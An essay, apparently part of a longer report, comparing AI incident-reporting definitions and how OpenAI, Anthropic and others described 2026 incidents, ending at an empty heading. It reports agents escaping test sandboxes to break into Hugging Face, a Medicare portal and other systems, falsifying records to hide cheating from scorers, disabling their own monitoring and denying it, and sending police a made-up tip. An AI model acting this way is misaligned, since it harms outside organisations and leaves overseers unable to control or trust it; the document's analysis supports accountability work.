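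A company must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. None of these items requires the company to explain what caused the event or which of its own decisions contributed.

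The public can't read the reports, because the law exempts them from California's public records act. From January 2027 the office will publish annual summaries of anonymised, combined information, so outsiders may never learn which companies filed reports. California's approach is therefore closer to aviation's confidential reporting than to AIID. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million if it fails to report.

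New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both shorten the deadline to 72 hours, but Fischer and Presta write that the two laws use essentially California's definition. New York's legislature had first passed a broader definition in 2025, which included a frontier model acting autonomously without a user's request if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

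The table compares these terms with those of the databases and the federal guidance.

| Term | Does it require harm? | Does it imply a cause? | Who acts in the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID: incident | Alleged harm or near harm | No, the AI system need only be "implicated" | Nobody, but separate fields name the developer and deployer |
| AIAAIC: incident | Disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | No | Nobody, but separate fields name the developer and deployer |
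| OECD: incident | Yes, including infringement of rights | Yes, the development or use of AI | Nobody |
| OECD: hazard | No, plausible future harm is enough | Yes, a plausible link to AI | Nobody |
| EU: serious incident | Yes, one of four serious results | Yes, an incident or malfunction of an AI system, even if indirect | Nobody |
| California: critical safety incident | Yes in three parts, no in the fourth | Yes | The model, in the part on deception |
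| New York and Illinois | Essentially as in California | Essentially as in California | Essentially as in California |
| US federal guidance: control incident | No | Yes, an agent's uninstructed actions | The AI agent |
| US federal guidance: control near miss | No | No particular cause | Nobody |

None of the definitions makes the developer the actor. That is reasonable for a term used only to decide whether to file a report, because the writer can name the developer in the report itself. But if a company takes its wording from the definition, nothing prompts it to name the developer.

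### Hugging Face and the thresholds

The first prominent test of California's definition came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state said the intrusion didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the definition's part on deception could still apply, and it also requires evidence of increased catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no AI agent's escape had yet clearly met the definition in California's law or its two successors.

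OpenAI reported the intrusion to the EU AI Office, which found its disclosures insufficient and requested information from both OpenAI and Anthropic. One of Anthropic's models had got into three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

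The larger difference between Europe and California seems to be that Europe had an office with the power to ask questions, and it had gained its enforcement powers only in August. The AI Office can ask a developer for information to check whether it follows the Act without first deciding that a serious incident has occurred, so a request is not evidence that Europe's definition covered what California's had missed. Lawyers disagree about whether the intrusion was a serious incident. Herbosch (2026), in Lawfare's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report it but that similar events in future might not qualify. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably didn't cover the intrusion, since it led to none of the four serious results.

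California used other laws instead. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable". His complaint uses strongly accountable language. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes him accusing the company of testing models it "knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable testing environment". OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for "misaligned model activity", a problem it said every major AI laboratory has found.

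The complaint also alleges that OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Loss of control is one of SB 53's incident categories, but it counts only if someone dies or is injured. If the allegation is correct, the state learned of these events through an investigation, after the company had reason to be defensive. With a lower threshold, the state might have learned of at least some of them earlier, through routine, blame-free reports.

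A month after disclosing the intrusion, OpenAI itself urged California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also want California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has to report. But it doesn't have to review the definition of "critical safety incident", which determines what they have to report.

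### When the deadline starts

The 15-day and 72-hour reporting deadlines apply only to events that meet the definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached an Australian Medicare portal before it told the Australian government. That delay would have missed both deadlines, but only if the breach met the definition.

Even when an event counts, California's 15 days begin only when the developer discovers it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another case, in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about a delay of roughly two months, but most of it came before the discovery. A deadline that counts from discovery penalises slow reporting but does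 nothing about slow or minimal monitoring.

No general federal law fills these gaps. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that American companies have no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leak. A developer that finds alarming behaviour in a test may not have to disclose it under any of these rules.

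### The AI system as the source

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary guidance for such cases. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten practices for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents. The agencies use the Trump administration's term "super intelligence", or SI, for systems that companies are already building and testing.

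NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which an agent "takes significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those policies, controls or measures must define the task or keep it under human oversight, and they can be explicit or implicit. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. If an agent obeys a command that a hacker hid in a web page, the action counts as instructed.

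The event can happen during development, testing or use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. Hoefer gives the example of an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and, between May and August, submitted 20 incomplete applications. The department processed none of them. California's law wouldn't cover the case, and the EU's probably wouldn't either, but Hoefer thinks it looks much like a control incident.

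A "control near-miss" is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an engineer had noticed that the model could reach the real website and had blocked it in time, that would be a near miss. The visa applications themselves count as an incident, even though nobody was hurt. Near misses at AI companies are therefore milder than those that hospitals report, and the two aren't directly comparable.

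This definition is probably the most useful official one for learning, because it covers failures before they injure anyone. In a footnote, the agencies distinguish a control incident from an ordinary cybersecurity incident by saying that an SI system "is the source of a control incident". In a cybersecurity incident, a system or information is the target. The distinction helps an engineer respond to a control incident, because she needs to stop the agent rather than search for an intruder.

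It also changes the operator's role. In the definition, the operator sets the rules and the agent breaks them. The agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error". That wording presents the agent as the one acting and leaves out who made the error.

A hospital that adopted the same approach might define a "staff control incident" as a nurse's uninstructed action that compromised a ward's safeguards. The night nurse who keyed in 50 would be the source of the morphine overdose. The report might omit the alarm that the hospital had switched off, because a nurse can't compromise a safeguard that isn't running. An AI developer with few controls could likewise have few incidents to report, because its agents would have few controls to compromise. Including implicit policies in the definition reduces this problem, but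 the operator will usually decide afterwards what its implicit policies were.

The word "uninstructed" also means that a company must conclude it didn't direct the agent's action before reporting a control incident. Every such report distances the company from what happened, however candid the rest of it is. That conclusion may be true, and it doesn't settle whether the company took reasonable care. But it could help a company accused under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires intentional access. It also fits badly with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's claim that in many cases agents simply followed instructions. If he is right about a particular case, that case may not be a control incident.

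The definition applies to the action rather than the goal, though, so a break-in would still count as uninstructed if the company had only told the agent to pass a test. It therefore covers the case where Ferguson's comparison with a hammer was weakest.

The practices themselves bring the operator's role back into the account. They include limiting an agent's access to what its task requires, stating the limits of the task clearly, and restricting network connections to an approved list where possible. They also include expecting agents to find and exploit misconfigurations "frequently", so a developer that has read them can hardly describe such an exploit as a surprise. Hoefer notes that the guidance also calls for root-cause analysis and after-action reports, which should reach the people who set up the test.

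An agency could turn these practices into questions on a reporting form: who approved the agent's access to the network, which safeguards the operator had reduced, and whether anyone had noticed the weakness earlier. A company could answer all three without admitting negligence, and its account would name its own decisions as well as the agent's actions. But the practices are voluntary, and a company can use the federal term without answering any of these questions.

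Journalists may not keep the term either. The headline of Townsend (2026), *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, replaces "control incident" with "rogue", the word that critics most dislike. "SI control incident" was always unlikely to be used in a headline, and an agency that wants reporters to avoid "rogue" will have to offer them a shorter term.

The division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users is still unsettled. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the resulting report in November, lists clarifying these responsibilities among the tasks for future work.

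## How AI companies described their own failures in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published several accounts of how their models had got into other organisations' computer systems. Nearly every sentence about harm in these accounts has a model as its subject. The accounts differ more in which company decisions they mention, what they give as the cause and who gets credit for noticing the intrusions. Both companies revised their explanations as they investigated, and the later versions were mostly more critical of the company.

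### OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The models worked in a sandbox, but agents escaped and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own in a post titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation".

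The title names the two companies that responded to the incident but omits its cause. "OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test" would have been shorter and more informative.

The post itself is franker. Its second sentence attributes the intrusion to OpenAI's models, "all with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". OpenAI also explained that it ran the test without the filters that keep its public models from attempting risky hacking. It gave a fair reason for both decisions, since a test of what a model can do is of little use if the model refuses to try. But it also called the test environment "highly isolated", even though the models had gotten out of it.

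OpenAI wrote that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution", which describes how they behaved but doesn't explain why. The company had known of its involvement for only a day and probably couldn't have said much more, but it could have written that it didn't yet know the cause.

OpenAI's July post is most misleading about who noticed the intrusion. Right after describing how a model had run code on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company learned of the intrusion and then, on 17 July, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later an alert flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's own network, and staff connected it to Hugging Face only on 20 July. The quoted sentence is true of OpenAI's network,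 but many readers would have taken it to cover Hugging Face's servers too. The post's next paragraph did credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems.

OpenAI began an update on 28 July with the assurance that "No models planned for upcoming release were involved in exploiting Hugging Face". In August, it disclosed that a model from the same family as Astra, its next release, had gained administrator access inside OpenAI's own network on 19 July. That model was separate from Astra and had different later training, and OpenAI may not have known about its involvement by 28 July. The assurance was accurate either way because it covered only Hugging Face, but a customer waiting for Astra would probably have wanted to know about the related model too.

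### Two accounts published on the same day

The technical report came out on 26 August together with OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The two describe the same events in different language. In the report, early warning signs "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the post they "should have". Only the post's wording is an admission that OpenAI fell short. The report's sentence "Cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7" doesn't name who resumed them, whereas OpenAI wrote in the post that "we restarted cybersecurity evaluations" and that the incident "should never have occurred".

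The report discloses a damaging decision that the post leaves out, although the post's language is more accountable. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal software store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required".

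According to the post, an internal team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, and the leaders who handled an outage in early July hadn't grasped its significance. The post doesn't mention that staff had considered stopping a run but let it continue.

The report's sentence about the on-call staff is close to what advocates of blame-free language ask for, because it identifies them by role and records their decision without judging it. But it doesn't give their reason. They may have thought the agents could do no harm inside the sandbox, or lacked the authority to stop an expensive test. At Etsy, that explanation would have been the main point of the review. OpenAI wrote that it was still examining how it responds to such warnings, so it may still publish an explanation.

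The report attributes the models' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led agents away from their goals. This resembles Reason's Swiss cheese, in which the holes briefly line up, but Reason would have asked who made the holes. Much of the answer is elsewhere in the report:

- OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent.
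- Its training had sometimes rewarded models for probing systems they weren't meant to use.
- It had given agents a shared password to the software store, so they could set up their first message board without exploiting any flaw.
- None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and the test's creators had suggested that some might be impossible.

The combination may have been rare, but OpenAI was responsible for most of its parts, and several were routine.

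In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that OpenAI's report also omits the instructions its researchers gave the agents. She found the report less technical than Hugging Face's slightly shorter review, which included code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had good reason to withhold details that might help an attacker, but that reason applies less to the instructions, which would show what the company had told the agents not to do.

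Klonick's complaint that OpenAI's apology doubled as an advertisement partly applies to the August post too. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about what "highly capable AI agents" can now do, which also describes its product. But other companies can use the warning, and OpenAI also took costly steps. It had paused some training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

### A security incident or "misalignment"?

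On 4 September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki. They found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received roughly 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

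OpenAI referred to "our agents", which at least made clear whose they were. But it wrote only that they "wrote to several internet sites", a mild description of filling someone else's website with thousands of messages. Elsewhere in the statement, OpenAI left the agents out, writing of the events at Hugging Face that "misalignment led to security impact to us and third parties". That sentence attributes the harm to an abstract noun and names no agent that could be asked what it knew.

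The statement is much more useful on why OpenAI had kept quiet about the wiki. OpenAI had classed the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident, followed the usual procedure for those and disclosed it the day after making the connection. It had considered the wiki "an instance of misalignment" similar to ones it had already shared, and had traditionally reported misalignment in research publications. In both cases agents had used somebody else's systems without permission. The Hugging Face intrusion was far more serious, but the category also determined who would hear about the event, much as classing GM's ignition switch problem as a matter of "customer convenience" kept it out of the recall process.

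OpenAI conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and promised a framework. It also argued that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. That is true, but a company doesn't need an industry standard to tell a website's owner that the company's software has been posting there.

The earlier publications that OpenAI cited don't supply the missing information. They apparently include *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI posted the day before the Hugging Face disclosure. It describes "unwanted actions" and "novel failures" by a model that OpenAI was using internally. The post might help a researcher who studies persistent models, but the owner of an affected website couldn't learn from it that the site had been affected.

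Fortune (2026) pointed out that the statement also left out what OpenAI had known about the wiki and when. Engadget cites a Reuters report that the company had learned of the problem weeks earlier and kept quiet while it dealt with criticism over Hugging Face. Fortune also reported that, within days, independent researchers had found more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had posted messages or shared data.

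### The apology to Australia

Neither the July post nor the wiki statement contained an apology. OpenAI did apologise to Australia, where on 18 June one of its agents had got into a data portal for Medicare, the country's universal health care system.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reconstructs how the Australian government learned of the breach. OpenAI says it discovered the breach in mid-August, while reviewing old training and testing activity. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, it sent a five-paragraph email, signed off "Best", to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff read the email the next day, told Australia's cyber intelligence agency on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September.

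The sign-off attracted attention, but the email was fairly specific. It identified an affected web page and a data file, and outlined how the model had got in. A sterner email to the same inbox would have met the same delays. OpenAI needed to tell somebody senior in August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays on the government's side.

Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) quotes the company's apology of 29 September: "We are sorry and working to do better in the future." OpenAI also called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" that represented "an emerging global challenge". OpenAI is the subject of the apology, but the later description makes the breach an example of a worldwide problem that no particular company has caused. The incident may well have been new, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI took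 about four weeks to report it.

OpenAI addressed that delay more directly, saying it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account but should have shared preliminary findings sooner. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company admitted it should have done more to notify the government promptly and work with it. This is the clearest acceptance of responsibility in any of OpenAI's accounts. It concerns what people at the company did or failed to do, so OpenAI could not make a model the subject of the sentence.

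Before OpenAI apologised, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had called the incident "obviously unacceptable". Afterwards, he said the company had been very constructive and open since the breach became public. OpenAI's candour may explain his change in tone, but by then the company was also cooperating and had agreed to send an executive to a parliamentary inquiry.

On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the cause might be "benign", meaning that the agents had merely been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. "Benign" could describe only the cause, since the agents weakened the monitoring whatever their reason. OpenAI's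 admission that it couldn't explain the behaviour was more informative than its suggestion of a harmless cause.

### Anthropic's blameless postmortem

OpenAI's July disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model got into a real organisation's systems. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

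All three incidents happened in test environments built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic attributed this to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and to "a misconfiguration" that left the machines online. Neither phrase identifies who was supposed to close the connection. Anthropic was clearer about the missing precautions, writing that careful checks of internet access before the tests and live monitoring during them would have helped. It added that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly.

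Anthropic's statement of responsibility is unusual. It wrote that many factors contributed, but that in keeping with "a blameless postmortem culture" it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Etsy used the phrase for how a company treated its own engineers, whereas Anthropic uses it for how it will treat another company, Irregular. The post contains no explanation from the people who set up the tests, and "as if" leaves open how much responsibility Anthropic accepts. The commitment is still useful in practice, because Anthropic can't use Irregular's share of the fault as a reason to delay its own repairs.

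Anthropic concluded that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. In Anthropic's account, the models attacked real systems because they misidentified those systems as part of the exercise.

This diagnosis suited Anthropic because a company can fix a network setting quickly, while a model that attacks strangers' computers is a defect in its main product. Anthropic also listed four contrasts with OpenAI. Three favoured Anthropic, including that it had found the incidents through "a proactive review" and that its newest model had stopped once it identified the target as real. The review was proactive towards the affected organisations, but it began only after OpenAI's disclosure.

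Some of the language was also mild for what had happened. After Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry and 15 real systems ran it, Anthropic wrote that the lengths to which the model went "fall short of ideal behavior".

However, the post contained the best evidence against its own conclusion. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7 had carried on after recognising that its target was real, and quoted Mythos 5's reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". An attentive reader could therefore have questioned the diagnosis in July, which is a good reason to publish the facts along with the conclusion.

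### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. One was "motivated reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in a way that lets it continue. The other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Anthropic also traced possible causes to its own training. By spring 2026 it was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, and human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms. To test whether such flaws matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems much more often than the company's normal models did. The result doesn't prove that flawed tasks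 caused the July incidents, but it points readers to a company decision they can question, which the word "misalignment" alone doesn't do.

The post is less consistent about security. Anthropic described a failure of operational security, but also wrote that its "internal security posture was not a contributing factor". It seems to have been distinguishing its own network from Irregular's. But Anthropic wrote the instructions for the tests and decided how closely to monitor them, and it acknowledged that its security work had missed tests run by third parties.

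In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that withdrew part of the July diagnosis. The company wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It said it had changed its view because it had hurried in July to disclose quickly and had since used better methods.

In one method, researchers returned to a point in the record of an incident, edited the evidence the model saw and let it continue from there. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed individual pieces of evidence, without the rest of the record, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning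 had been biased towards whatever let it finish the task.

The blameless method depends on honest explanations from whoever was involved, which is a problem for anyone who wants to apply it to AI agents. Anthropic's July account relied on an explanation from the model that turned out to be unreliable. Mythos 5 was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic treats this as another sign that the model's answers are inconsistent. Although it resembles how pilots respond to confidentiality, it would be rash to assume that the model was afraid of anything.

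The assessment also corrected other parts of the July account. When researchers replayed the incident in which the newest model had stopped, it usually continued the attack, so its stopping the first time may have been luck. The summary of the Opus 4.7 incident included the deletion of records, which the July post hadn't mentioned. Anthropic had also missed a fourth incident, from January, and discovered it only while assembling records to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

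An outside event may have contributed to Anthropic's revised diagnosis. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed the incident in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The agent was running Mythos 5, and the testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a misconfigured sandbox couldn't explain what it did. Anthropic doesn't give this as a reason for the revision, but its August post discusses the institute's case alongside its own.

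The September version is more credible partly because it is worse for the company. But it was also useful to Anthropic, which was arguing for a coordinated slowdown in AI development, because the assessment cites the difficulty of testing models as a reason for one. The September version also replaced August's "motivated reasoning" with "biased reasoning", which sounds less deliberate. Anthropic still thought the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been offline, so it kept the operational cause alongside the new one.

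### The accounts side by side

| Account | Company decisions or lapses it mentions | Main cause given | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 21 July | Running tests with reduced safeguards | Models "hyperfocused" on the test | No apology |
| OpenAI, 26 August (report) | Letting a run continue, sharing a password, rewarding unwanted behaviour | A "rare and unexpected confluence" | Early signs "could have" prompted action |
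| OpenAI, 26 August (post) | Reduced safeguards, weak escalation of warnings | Misaligned models, too few internal safeguards | Early signs "should have" prompted action |
| OpenAI, 5 September (wiki) | Treating misalignment as a research matter | Misalignment | Disclosure practices "need to expand" |
| OpenAI, 29 September (Australia) | Late notice, fewer safeguards on an internal model | A "new kind of cyber incident" | "We are sorry" |
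| Anthropic, 30 July | Too little checking and monitoring | Misconfiguration and mistaken beliefs | "As if the responsibility were ours alone" |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Overlooking third-party tests, dismissing warnings about training tasks | Operational failure and two alignment problems | Efforts "have not been perfect" |
| Anthropic, September | Strong claims based on a hurried analysis, gaps in testing before release | Biased reasoning and recklessness, with the internet open | Withdrew part of the July diagnosis |

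Neither company's language about responsibility reliably shows how much it disclosed. OpenAI's technical report is its most guarded document, yet it has the longest list of the company's own decisions. OpenAI issued its warmest statement, the apology to Australia, only after the government had made the breach public.

These few texts can't show how honest AI companies are in general. They all come from two companies, and they exclude incidents that developers found but didn't disclose. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly said that the first two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern. OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw to get out, while Anthropic's used an open connection, so "circumvented" and "misconfiguration" may each be accurate for the event it describes. Nobody has tested how readers understood any of these accounts.

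The accounts give a fairly clear picture of how the companies found out. Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records, and OpenAI found the Medicare incident the same way. The Next Web argued that automated detection had never caught an agent breaking out at either company. That is slightly unfair, because an automated alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its agents. The earlier automated alert, on 27 June, is more troubling, because the test continued even though people investigated the alert correctly. Better monitoring wouldn't have been enough without a rule about when to stop the test.

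### What outsiders wrote

Outsiders also named AI as the actor. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before OpenAI had identified the agents as its own, said the intrusion was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Hugging Face had no reason to protect OpenAI. A sentence about what agents did isn't necessarily an attempt to hide who ran them, because the writer may not know yet. But Hugging Face did have its own reputation to consider. A break-in by a new kind of attacker is less embarrassing than an ordinary one, and the company added that it had analysed the attack largely with its own AI.

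The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Its full title ends with "hacking incident", and it refers plainly to an "attack" on Hugging Face. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

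METR also corrected OpenAI on the motive. In July, OpenAI had written that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR found that the models could already produce the answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could hide their cheating. OpenAI's August post gives an explanation similar to METR's, but its technical report, published the same day, still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions.

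The two organisations also seem to disagree about tampering. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it had observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. They may have been referring to different logs, but this is unclear from their accounts, and it affects how far anyone can trust a reconstruction based on those records.

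METR's independent account is blunter about the agents, but it covers almost none of OpenAI's decisions because OpenAI set the terms of METR's review. OpenAI chose the period that the researchers would examine, and the earlier incidents during training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network and OpenAI's handling of the investigation were all out of scope. METR therefore couldn't assess why staff had let a run continue on 27 June.

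METR disclosed the terms of its work with OpenAI. Its researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR said the report noted every removal that was important to its conclusions. In a footnote, METR added that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stood by its substantive claims.

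The footnote applies the case for blame-free language to a company and shows a drawback. METR gained access to records that no critic had seen, but that access gave it a reason to be gentle with the company that supplied them. Disclosing this pressure helps readers allow for it, though they can't know which sentences it changed. Anthropic's agreement with METR looks stronger because it initially runs for eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

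A smaller case involved Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. In October, agents probed its website and impersonated its staff in three events involving a company called Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI's account is titled *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, which makes the agents the subject even though Epoch AI was the target. In two lines, the longer form of the title and the summary also tell readers that this happened "during a third-party alignment evaluation", that Trajectory Labs is the company to ask about it, and that the agents reached no private data.

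## One AI incident written in four ways

In July 2026 a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The tip did little damage, and Anthropic and the police have both described what happened, so the incident is convenient for comparing ways to write the same report.

### What happened

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that, in the test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", one of which concerned an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false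 tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July the model filled in the form. It wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", named a street and asked the police to get in touch. The website contained no description of a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields empty, so the police couldn't have replied.

The tip was never forwarded to detectives because it had been marked as spam. Officials haven't explained why, so nobody outside the department can tell whether a safeguard worked or the city was lucky.

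The police say Anthropic told them about the tip on 7 October and said it had discovered the tip on 28 September. They called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, a total of 81 days. Anthropic's report gives 8 October as the date it shared the finding. The company met the department that day, which may explain the difference.

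The four versions below are illustrations. Neither Anthropic nor the police wrote them.

### With no actor

> *Illustration:* During an automated test on 18 July, a false tip about an unsolved homicide was submitted through a police website. The tip was marked as spam and not forwarded. It was identified on 28 September, and the department was notified on 7 October.

All of this is true, including that the tip went no further, but it leaves out who ran the test and even that an AI model wrote the tip.

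The police could still use this version. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that officers found the submission in the website's records after Anthropic contacted them. Officers could do that search with just a date and the website's name, though they would also want to know whom to ask about other false tips. A regulator or a court would first have to find out who ran the test. An engineer at another company might check whether her own tests can reach live forms, but she wouldn't know which precaution had failed.

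A local television station's headline, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (Wilson, 2026), came close to this wording. It makes the tip the subject and mentions AI, but a reader could easily assume that a prankster had used a chatbot.

### With the model as the actor

> *Illustration:* On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 made up a tip about an unsolved homicide and sent it to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it had seen someone who matched a description, although the website gave none. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

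This version is much more useful to an engineer, who can test whether other models also write false first-person statements when filling in forms. The police can tell staff what such a tip looks like. A regulator can tell from the model's name which company to contact, but finds no decision in this version to ask about. A court has the same problem, because it can't hold a model liable and would need to know what Anthropic did.

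Writers who make the model the actor also have to choose verbs. The summary of Rosenberg's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) describes the model as posing as someone with knowledge of the case. Anthropic thought Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task" and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. Both descriptions could be fair. A detective who read the tip would have been misled, whatever the model's reason for writing it. A writer could instead use "wrote that it had seen someone", which describes the text and leaves the model's purpose open.

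Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the incident under "Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". This heading also makes the model the actor, and "should not have" is a judgment of the model. Anthropic can reasonably want a model to know, without being told, that it shouldn't send the police a fake murder tip. But a reader who sees only the heading won't learn that the instructions hadn't ruled out submitting the form.

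### With the company as the actor

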